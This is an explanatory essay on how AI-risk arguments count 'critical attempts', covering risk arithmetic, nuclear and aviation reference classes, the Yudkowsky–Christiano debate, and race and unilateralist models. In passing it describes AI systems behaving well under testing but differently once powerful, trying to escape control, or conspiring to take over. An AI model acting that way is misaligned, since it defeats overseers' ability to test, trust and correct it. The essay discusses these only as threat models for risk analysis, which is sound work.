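# What counts as one critical attempt in AI risk arguments

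## What a critical attempt is and why the unit of count matters

In arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a critical attempt is a step that could fail so badly that nobody could undo the failure or try again. The failure is usually human extinction or AI systems permanently taking control of the world from humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses the phrase "first critical try", and some version of it appears in much of the later discussion.

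Many arguments about AI catastrophe involve counting attempts. A writer might claim that humanity gets one try, that each of five companies gets one, or that a billion conversations with an AI model each carry a tiny risk. The unit of count is whatever the argument treats as one attempt, and the per-unit risk is the probability that one such unit, taken alone, leads to the catastrophe. Writers often state the risk without stating the unit. Readers can then assume different units, since there are at least six plausible ones for AI. A 2% risk per unit may be a moderate worry with one choice of unit but means near-certain disaster with another.

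### Irreversible failure and likely failure

Whether an attempt is critical depends only on what would follow if it failed. This is easy to confuse with how likely it is to fail, which is a separate question.

Any action is a critical attempt if it relies on an assumption that would be fatal if false, however unlikely that is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of taking a first sip from a bottle of water, which relies on the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is false, the drinker dies and learns nothing from the mistake. The sip is therefore a critical attempt with respect to that assumption, but nobody worries about it because poisoned bottled water is extremely rare. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano is similar. If it somehow set off an eruption that ended humanity, there would be no second experiment, but the existing evidence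 may make this so improbable that the experiment is perfectly reasonable.

The first try stands out only because it comes before any experience of the same kind. Later tries also matter, since a person who never wants to be poisoned needs the second and third bottles to be safe as well.

An irreversible attempt is frightening when there is some reason to expect it to fail, so the AI argument needs a further premise. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers could practise beforehand in settings that closely resembled the real one and where failures did less harm. AI developers can also learn from smaller failures, for instance by catching a model trying to escape their control. Someone who thinks the critical attempt with AI is likely to fail has to hold that developers will learn too little from such practice, perhaps because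 a capable AI could behave well in tests and differently once it has real power. That may be true, but it does not follow from irreversibility, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this premise.

### Six units, one inside another

The candidates for the unit of count form a rough hierarchy, from the organisation down to a single task.

| Unit | What counts as one |
|---|---|
| Developer | A company, state or group that builds its own advanced AI models |
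| Training run | One continuous process of computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds |
| Released model | A trained model that its developer makes available to people outside the organisation |
| Fine-tune | A model that someone makes by training an existing one further, often someone other than its first developer |
| Instance | One running copy of a model |
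| Episode | One bounded piece of work by an instance, from the start of a task to its end |

A developer carries out several training runs, some of which lead to released models. A released model may have many fine-tunes, each model or fine-tune can run as many instances, and an instance may work through one episode or many. These levels don't always nest strictly. Developers abandon some runs, keep some models for internal use, and run instances of models before releasing them, so a dangerous instance might not belong to any released model. A fine-tune descends from the original developer's training run, but that developer may have no control over it.

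### From one unit to many

Suppose that *n* units each carry the same risk *p*, and that they are independent, which means that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single unit passes without catastrophe is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* of them do is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

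The formula also holds where a catastrophe would end the series, since it depends only on whether every unit passes safely.

A per-unit risk of 2% produces different totals depending on the unit. If the unit is the developer and there are five developers, the total is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the unit is the training run and each developer carries out ten runs, there are 50 units and the total is 64%. "A 2% risk" could describe either case, so the figure is ambiguous until its author names the unit. An author who meant 2% per developer would express the same risk as about 0.2% per training run.

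Multiplying *p* by *n* gives nearly the same answer as the formula only while the product is small. Five times 2% is 10%, which is close to the right answer, but fifty times 2% is 100%, which is much too high. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) describes an example of this error. In June 2011, after the Fukushima accident, an engineer and an economist wrote in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within thirty years was a certainty. They had divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year), then multiplied the result by the number of reactors and by 30. This gave 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe. They had calculated the expected number of accidents, which can exceed 1, and read it as a probability, which cannot. With the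 same inputs, the formula gives a probability of about 39% for France and 71% for Europe, which is alarming but leaves a fair chance of no accident.

### Flights, hours and reactor-years

Aviation and nuclear power had to settle on a denominator long before anyone argued about AI, and the choice can alter a comparison a good deal. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero* sets the accident rates of US airlines beside those of scheduled commuter operators:

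| Accidents | Airlines | Commuter operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 departures | 0.314 | 0.714 | 2.3 |
| Per 100,000 flight hours | 0.162 | 1.303 | 8.0 |

Both rows describe the same operations, but commuter flying looks a little over twice as dangerous as airline flying when measured by the flight and eight times as dangerous by the hour. The two ratios differ because commuter flights are shorter. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives the average flight time, about 1 hour 56 minutes for the airlines and 33 minutes for the commuter operators. An hour of commuter flying therefore includes about three and a half times as many take-offs and landings as an hour of airline flying.

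Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that landing takes up about 1% of a typical 1.5-hour flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* explains that most researchers prefer to count flights for this reason. Counting hours or miles makes an operator of short flights look more dangerous than it is. AI risk should likewise be counted in the unit to which the danger attaches. If the danger lies mostly in what training does to a model, counting conversations will mislead in much the same way as counting flight hours.

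Nuclear engineers usually count in reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, quote the first large American safety study, from 1975, which put the chance of a core melt (the fuel in a reactor melting) at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the whole country, with 100 reactors in operation, that came to one in 200 per year. Rose and Sweeting used the historical record and found four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years of power generation, or one in about 3,700. For a world with 443 reactors, that is about three core melts every 25 years. A reader could easily find the rate reassuring when it is given per reactor and intolerable when the same rate is given for the world. The uncertainty is large because there were only four events, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.7 core melts in those 25 years.

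The numerator also involves choices. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, found 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in about 1,300, from nearly the same period. Lévêque included partial melts and early reactors that Rose and Sweeting left out as experimental. Lévêque also counted the three melted reactors at Fukushima as three accidents, whereas Rose and Sweeting counted them as one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Wider definitions of failure raise the figure further. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the historical frequency of an accident at the top level of the international severity scale at 14% for a span of five years worldwide, and the probability of at least one accident at level 4 or above at 67%. Anyone counting AI "failures" has to make the same decisions about what to include.

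### One event, many classes

Philosophers of probability call the difficulty behind these choices the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the event alone does not determine which frequency to use as its probability. A flight on one of the early Boeing 737s belongs to the class of all commercial jet flights, in which Boeing reports 1.05 airplanes lost per million departures since 1959. It also belongs to the class of flights on the 737-100 and 737-200, where the rate is 1.76. Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer events, and in the narrowest class, which contains only this flight, the frequency can only be zero or one.

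The spread is wider for nuclear reactors. Lévêque reports safety calculations of 7.2 core melts per million reactor-years for one French series of reactors and 0.27 for the later EPR design, about 27 times fewer, so a worldwide average over both would not describe either one. Fukushima shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. When the plant was built, experts put the chance of an earthquake there above magnitude 8 at less than one in 50,000 per year. Later historical research identified six great earthquakes on that stretch of coast since 869, all probably above magnitude 8, which is about one in 190 per year.

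Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem is not limited to accounts that define probability as frequency. Accounts on which a probability is a physical tendency, a logical relation or a rational degree of belief meet versions of the same problem once they are specific enough to guide reasoning. An account that allows any coherent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but does not make clear why anyone should act on the resulting number. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that one speaks of the probability of an accident given a flight of this type, and never of the probability of the accident on its own. This settles what a probability is, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which condition a person facing a decision ought to use.

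*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An AI catastrophe would be an especially difficult individual case, because the training run that led to it would belong to several reference classes. It would be one of all training runs so far, one of the few at the frontier of capability, and perhaps the only one ever to produce a system able to overpower humanity. The frequency of catastrophe among all training runs so far is zero, and the last class has no past cases from which to estimate a frequency.

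### Three questions for any unit

Any of the six units can be the basis for counting critical attempts, and three questions help to judge whether a unit suits a given argument.

1. Can one failure of this unit be irreversible?
2. Can anyone attach a probability to it?
3. Do the units fail together?

The answer to the first question determines whether the unit is a critical attempt. If people can always contain the failure of one unit and try again, the catastrophe requires several failures, so the formula for the probability of at least one failure does not give the probability of catastrophe.

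Aviation has a record of 998 million jet departures since 1959, while a step that humanity has never taken has no record. Lévêque defends the use of probabilities for one-off events. On the subjective theory, a probability expresses how confident a well-informed person is, much like the odds at which that person would accept a bet, so it doesn't require repetition. The harder case is what Lévêque calls incompleteness, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes. Lévêque compares it to drawing from an urn that holds balls of unknown colours, and holds that probability theory cannot apply there. People disagree about whether the first AI system with the power to take over is a one-off event that can be given a probability or a case of incompleteness.

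The third question is whether the attempts are independent, as the formula assumes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of experiment sets off the supervolcano. If each experiment carried an independent 10% risk, fifty of them would carry a risk of more than 99%. But if the 10% reflects uncertainty about a single fact of geology, then either every such experiment is safe or the first one sets off the supervolcano, so fifty experiments carry the same 10% risk as one.

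## The whole project as one attempt: Yudkowsky's "first critical try"

The coarsest way to count critical attempts is to treat humanity's whole effort to survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, as a single attempt. Every developer, training run and conversation is only a part of it. Yudkowsky has set out this idea in two texts, four years apart, and the second started a long argument about exactly what is being counted.

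### Item 3 of "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of human thought, will kill everyone. Item 3 is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky writes that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at operating a system with a dangerous level of intelligence. An unaligned system at that level kills everybody, and then nobody can try again. Yudkowsky gives five examples of such a system:

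- one that can build molecular machinery and has permission to do so
- one that can build such machinery, and can also get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients
- one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks
- one that can treat people as machinery to manipulate, and has any two-way channel to them
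- one that can improve itself until it is able to hire that helper or manipulate people in that way

In the first example, the system doesn't need to escape, because its operators have already given it a job that could kill everyone.

In item 3, Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. He thinks that if people could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed the world, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. In item 4, he adds a time limit, since two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He regards the single try and the time limit as separate difficulties, either of which would threaten humanity on its own.

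The list also sets a low bar for success. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out some enormously powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In this argument, a failed attempt is one that kills everyone.

### Space probes, forts and a shoe company

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The essay compares the problem with projects in which engineers or generals could not go back and correct a mistake.

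NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. The engineers had expected something to go wrong eventually where they couldn't reach it, so they had built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery, and it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Yudkowsky concludes that the ability to send repairs makes a distant probe safer, but the probe is still out of reach, and any fault in the repair mechanism again leaves engineers unable to fix it.

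The Mars Observer probe, launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers and an excellent knowledge of the physics, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

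The third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of border forts France began building in 1929. French planners left a gap at the forested Ardennes. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. Yudkowsky thinks the planners' attempt to learn from the First World War made things worse because it left them confident in false beliefs.

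Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country gets only one try, because there will be many clashes between soldiers and France won't fall when its first soldier is killed. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share a property of its parts. The official sees that France can survive errors in parts of the war and infers that it can survive losing the war. Similarly, the founders of an athletic shoe company can discard a bad shoe and design another, but they get one try at the company, because at some point the money runs out or key employees give up.

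The charge is fair against anyone who reasons like the official, but survivable parts still matter because they affect how likely the whole is to succeed. Suppose that two shoe companies each get one try, and that each shoe design independently has a one in five chance of being good enough to sell. The company that can afford two designs has a 36% chance of finding a good one, while the company that can afford ten has an 89% chance.

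Yudkowsky counts safeguards in the same way. Some people hope that if one superintelligence turns on humanity, others will stop it, and people will get to try again. *Irretrievability* answers that if this plan fails, everyone is dead, so the plan is part of the single attempt. That is consistent, but it means no safeguard could change the number of attempts. Even if engineers could contain rogue AI 9,999 times in 10,000, humanity would still have one attempt, though at a much lower risk.

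Whether a failure is irretrievable also depends on whose goal is at stake. Yudkowsky notes that Mars Observer was one-shot for a manager who had staked a career on it, but not for humanity. The French case is less clear than the essay suggests. A commenter, citing the historian Bret Devereaux, explains that the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French field army could meet it. It did, but the army lost the battle. The commenter adds that France suffered less than half as many casualties in the Second World War as in the First, so someone who cared mainly about French lives might not count 1940 as the worse outcome. Human extinction leaves much less room for such disagreement, because it would defeat almost every human goal.

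### Learning something and learning enough

The best-known objection to item 3 comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to *AGI Ruin* with a list of agreements and disagreements. He accused Yudkowsky of often equivocating between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected researchers to learn a lot by trial and error.

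Yudkowsky does not make the second claim in item 3, where he says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. He comes closer to it in other items on the list, where he predicts that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence will not arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that problems developers have patched may return in smarter systems. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter compared Christiano's wording with the original list and called his wording a mild exaggeration, "25% strawman".

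Another commenter answers that the dispute is about whether people will learn enough. If Alice asks whether the paintings she sells this month will cover the rent, Bob doesn't help by saying that selling paintings brings in money. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. Having only one critical try is, if anything, a reason to value earlier experiments more. A person can therefore consistently believe that experiments are extremely valuable and that developers are not on course to do enough of them.

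Yudkowsky expects too little learning because people can only experiment safely on an AI that can't kill them, and such an AI, if it reasons correctly, will know that it can't. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show an employer whether they would steal a billion. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that runs war games about advanced AI, makes a similar point about rockets, which don't try to work out whether a flight is a test. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software has a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and the engineers can't read the code.

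The critics reply that a difference between two situations may not matter. In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker systems can substantially lower that probability. In his view, Yudkowsky describes ways this work could fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

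Other critics expect increasingly large, visible failures before any disaster. One of them wrote in a separate discussion that if AI ends in catastrophe, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all". Someone replied that developers might catch and correct a long series of failures, but the first real test of their monitoring would still come when an AI was able to take over.

A commenter called Ryan describes the disagreement as a quantitative one about how much of what developers learn from safe systems will still hold for dangerous ones, and finds nothing in *Irretrievability* that could settle it. This seems right. Mars Observer failed and the moon landing succeeded, although both teams had a great deal of relevant knowledge, so the two examples are weak evidence about whether AI developers will know enough.

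### Which event is the try?

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "one shot" itself. A commenter on the essay objects that whether the phrase is correct depends on how one divides events into shots, and prefers Yudkowsky's own alternative, "irretrievability". The commenter also wants separate arguments for the claims that the phrase combines, including that failure is permanent and that conditions change between safe tests and dangerous use. Showing that failure becomes permanent at the same step where conditions change takes a further argument.

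The problem is easy to see in the plan of handing AI safety research over to AIs, which many people hope will produce methods that humans could not find unaided. Ryan names three things in this plan that someone could call the first critical try:

- the whole project of handing over the work
- the first moment at which AIs could take over if all of them conspired against humanity
- the superintelligence that the trusted AIs eventually build

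These could turn out differently, since the AIs might pass up a chance to take over and later make an honest mistake in building their successor. Ryan thinks most of the problem is avoiding an earlier takeover and handing over to AIs that will do the job well. A probability for "the first critical try" is ambiguous unless the person giving it says which of these it refers to. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the moment when AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four forms of that advantage.

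Kokotajlo divides the phrase differently, calling a try critical if its failure would be unacceptable and first to the degree that it differs from everything before it. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending astronauts to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is hardly one. Another commenter calls this quality "firsty" and imagines humanity destroying a small asteroid with ten years' warning, then facing a similar one with six months' warning, and then one too large for all the world's nuclear weapons. Each would be a new kind of problem, despite the experience gained from the ones before.

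Under this definition, a later attempt in a series can be more of a first try than an earlier one. Kokotajlo expects several first critical tries as each generation of AI builds the next, because an aligned generation may still produce a misaligned successor. The definition also suggests two ways to reduce the danger. Developers can make a try less of a first by testing systems in situations very close to the real one, provided the AI can't tell the difference. They can also make it less critical by adding monitoring and backups, which make a failure less likely to be catastrophic.

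A commenter called Matthew asks whether any extinction risk would *not* be one-shot. Extinction is irreversible whether an asteroid, extreme global warming or genetically engineered psychopaths cause it. Matthew argues that if "one-shot" means only "irreversible", it adds nothing to "extinction". "First try" is also unclear. If deflecting a small asteroid counts as a first try at deflecting a large one, then humanity's first try at surviving AI might as well have been the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

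The most useful replies separate the threat from the attempts to deal with it. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails with years to spare, another can follow, so the asteroid imposes a time limit. A shield close to Earth would allow only one attempt, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived, when it would be too late to try another plan. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try by this definition because the system could prevent anyone from launching another.

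This answers Matthew for particular plans, but Yudkowsky counts everything people do to survive superintelligence as one attempt. Counted that way, surviving an asteroid is also one-shot, even if there is time for many missions. Calling the whole project "one-shot" therefore means little more than that the threat could cause extinction.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the word "first". If the phrase means the first general AI system, the commenter expects the claim to prove false, because early general systems will be too weak to overpower humanity. So far this has been correct. If it means the last system that people develop before they lose control, the commenter thinks "last try" would be a better name. The commenter also doubts that it would be humanity's try, since AI would probably do much of the work of building it. But item 3 instead concerns the first system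 able to kill everyone. That system may come long after the first general one, and it would be the last try only if it failed, which nobody can know beforehand.

### Stakes without a probability

With only one unit, the total risk is the per-unit risk. A count of one is therefore compatible with any probability of disaster, so the argument needs a separate estimate of that probability.

One commenter on *Irretrievability* notes that in war, attack and defence each get only one try, yet one side often succeeds. Germany had a single try in May 1940, and its plan worked. The commenter, who largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, thinks the real difficulty comes from the gap between safe tests and the real situation, and from how hard the problem itself is.

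Even within spaceflight, the odds vary widely with the task and the team. Yudkowsky thinks it would be crazy to give engineers a 10% chance of landing a probe if they believed that software updates had solved the problem of distance. A former aerospace engineer in the discussion puts the chance at about 0.3% for a clever, well-funded but naive team. The engineer also reports that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts, never made contact after launch or failed within days. The rate fell to about 20% for later cubesats, partly because builders could buy components that had already flown.

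Counting the whole project as one attempt does show how much is at stake. If failure would kill everyone, even a small chance of it is a good reason to demand strong evidence of safety before the attempt. Yudkowsky's case for near-certain failure depends on the other items in *AGI Ruin*.

Kokotajlo would give humanity about a two-thirds chance of success if the only problems were a single first critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two such tries, each carrying an independent one-third risk, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. Kokotajlo then adds the poor understanding of how AI works, the secrecy of the companies and, above all, the race between them, and arrives at an 80% or 90% chance of failure if the companies keep to their current plans. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow the race. These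 are rough judgements, but they show that estimating the probability requires an assumption about the number of tries, which here is more than one, and claims about the people making them.

### Surviving an endless series

If there can be two critical tries, there can be many more. One commenter on the essay argues that an aligned first system would be followed by a second, a third and so on. If the tries are independent and never stop, the commenter says, the risk of failure on the *n*th try has to shrink faster than 1/*n*. Otherwise failure is eventually certain, because the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

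This is close, but the exact condition is that the risks must have a finite sum. Call the risks *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, each below 100%. The chance of surviving the first *N* tries is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_*N*)

Since 1 − *p* is at most *e*^(−*p*), this product is at most *e*^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_*N*)). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some point add up to less than 1. The chance of any failure after that point can't exceed their sum, so some chance of never failing remains.

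The post *you must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* shows that endless survival is possible if the risks of all the attempts add up to a finite sum. It treats a finite sum as sufficient but not necessary, though for independent attempts it is both. The post also gives a good example of why it isn't enough for the risk to approach zero. Suppose there are ten attempts at 10% risk each, then a hundred at 1%, then a thousand at 0.1%, and so on. Each block adds 1 to the sum of the risks and cuts the chance of survival to a little over a third of what it was. After four blocks, the chance of survival is about 1.7%.

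Even if the risk shrinks faster than 1/*n*, its sum can still grow without limit, as it does for 1/(*n* ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares five series of risks. Where a formula contains *n*, the first attempt has *n* = 2, because a risk of 1/1 would be certain failure.

| Risk of each attempt | Chance of surviving 99 attempts | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0 |
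| 1/*n*: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(*n* ln *n*): 0.72, 0.30, 0.18, … | 5% | 0 |
| 1/*n*²: 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 51% | 50% |
| Halving: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 29% | 29% |

In the third row, the chance of survival still goes to zero, but so slowly that it takes about 10,000 attempts to fall from 5% to 2.5%. For risks that fall steadily, the commenter's condition is necessary but not sufficient. It also depends on the attempts being independent. If every attempt relied on the same alignment method, the whole series might carry no more risk than the first attempt, as with the supervolcano experiments.

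Marks expects the series to end after a finite number of rounds, either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that can manage the rest. Kokotajlo also expects AIs to find an alignment method that works for every later generation. Yudkowsky says in the discussion that a superintelligence beyond some threshold could easily align the next one, but he doubts that the first AIs to match human geniuses would be past that threshold. Another commenter thinks AI will keep changing long after humans have stopped contributing, and that each generation would have to build a benevolent successor without a single mistake. If the series does end, its length affects how safe each try must be. With ten independent and equally risky tries before the threshold, keeping the total risk to 10% would mean keeping the risk of each to about 1%.

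## One developer as one attempt: the claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The argument about the "first critical try" treats all of humanity as making one attempt. In the later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, count each developer as making one attempt. They claim that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

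The claim is conditional. It puts the chance of extinction close to 1 if somebody builds such a system, but doesn't estimate the chance that anybody will. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent it. A reviewer in Lawfare likewise thinks the book is really about what happens if engineers succeed.

### When the number of builders matters

If each builder's system is almost certain to kill everyone, builders after the first add almost nothing to the total risk. When the risk per system is lower, the number of builders makes a large difference. The table uses the formula for independent attempts.

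| Risk per builder | One builder | Two builders | Six builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Even in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though, the number of developers affects the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence. If each developer independently has a 30% chance of building one within some period, the chance that at least one does is 66% with three developers and 88% with six. The book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, calls for an international treaty because, if one country banned the work, developers elsewhere would carry on until somebody succeeded.

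The table also assumes that developers' outcomes are independent, which doesn't fit the book's argument well. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to the methods and state of knowledge that all developers currently share. Suppose a reader gives their argument a 50% chance of being right and thinks superintelligence would otherwise be safe. That reader should put the risk at 50% whether there is one developer or six, as with the supervolcano experiments.

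In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance of extinction but not near-certainty. One of his reasons is that people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and willing to act jointly with others. If that is possible, one developer might do it and another might not, so the number of developers would matter much more than it does for Yudkowsky and Soares.

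### A race with one winner

Developers can also affect one another before anybody finishes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which the first AI is so powerful that only the winner's precautions matter. The model has five quantities:

- *n*, the number of teams
- *c*, a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ
- µ, the importance of capability compared with cutting corners
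- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety)
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

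Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival succeed is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. The cut does damage only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The two balance when

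*s* = µ/(*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety and the chance is zero.

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it takes fewer precautions. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each race still has only one attempt, but the winner makes it less carefully in the larger race. Treating the 50% as a fixed risk per team and counting five independent attempts would give 97% instead of 80%.

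What the teams know also matters. The following risks come from the model's formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The risk is lowest in every case when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to hurry. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in the middle row, with µ at 5, five teams are safer than two. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

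Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. This conclusion assumes that the race ends with the first AI. If a second team could still build a disastrous system after the winner had built a safe one, the second team's precautions would matter too.

### Actors who can each do it alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a situation in which every actor does count, because each can bring about an outcome for everyone, whatever the others decide. One of their examples has twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, so the planet cools. In a real case they give, many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so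 in 1859.

Each actor in this model wants to go ahead only if doing so would be good for everyone, and none is racing or selfish. The true value of going ahead is *V*, and each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake when the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If this happens with probability *p*, the formula for independent attempts gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead.

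If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, one actor goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time. The actors are right on average, but the most optimistic one decides the outcome, so the chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50% with four actors and 65% with six.

The *p* in this formula is the probability that an actor decides to proceed, not the probability that its AI kills everyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superintelligence would be a terrible mistake for anyone, so the remaining question would be how many developers might misjudge the decision.

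The size of developers' errors matters as much as the number of developers. If *V* were −3 and the errors stayed the same, the chance that any of six actors went ahead would be under 1%, because well-meaning people rarely do something obviously disastrous. The curse is a serious problem for AI only if developers' estimates of the danger vary enough for some developers to mistake a catastrophe for a benefit. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same group of people may well make the same mistake, in which case each additional developer adds less risk than the formula gives.

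Actors who know about the curse can also correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if values like *V* are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four actors should proceed only when its estimate is above 1. In the example with *V* at −1, that cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, criticises people who talk as if the curse applied to every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues had already allowed that sufficiently rational agents could manage the problem even without communicating, but they doubt that people can do the reasoning in practice. They suggest voting or deferring to shared rules, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

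AI companies partly fit both models. They compete, like the teams in the race, and they sincerely disagree about the danger. A new entrant could therefore make its rivals less careful and be one more organisation that might misjudge the risk.

### A cap on each company's risk

A government could try to limit each developer's risk directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, includes a limit on the existential risk that each AI company may run. Independent assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and require each company to stay under a maximum.

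The limit is attractive because a company could meet it in several ways, such as slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

The project works through an example with invented numbers. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period. The risk limits reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month. It calls such a limit "enormously high" compared with the US aviation standard, which allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

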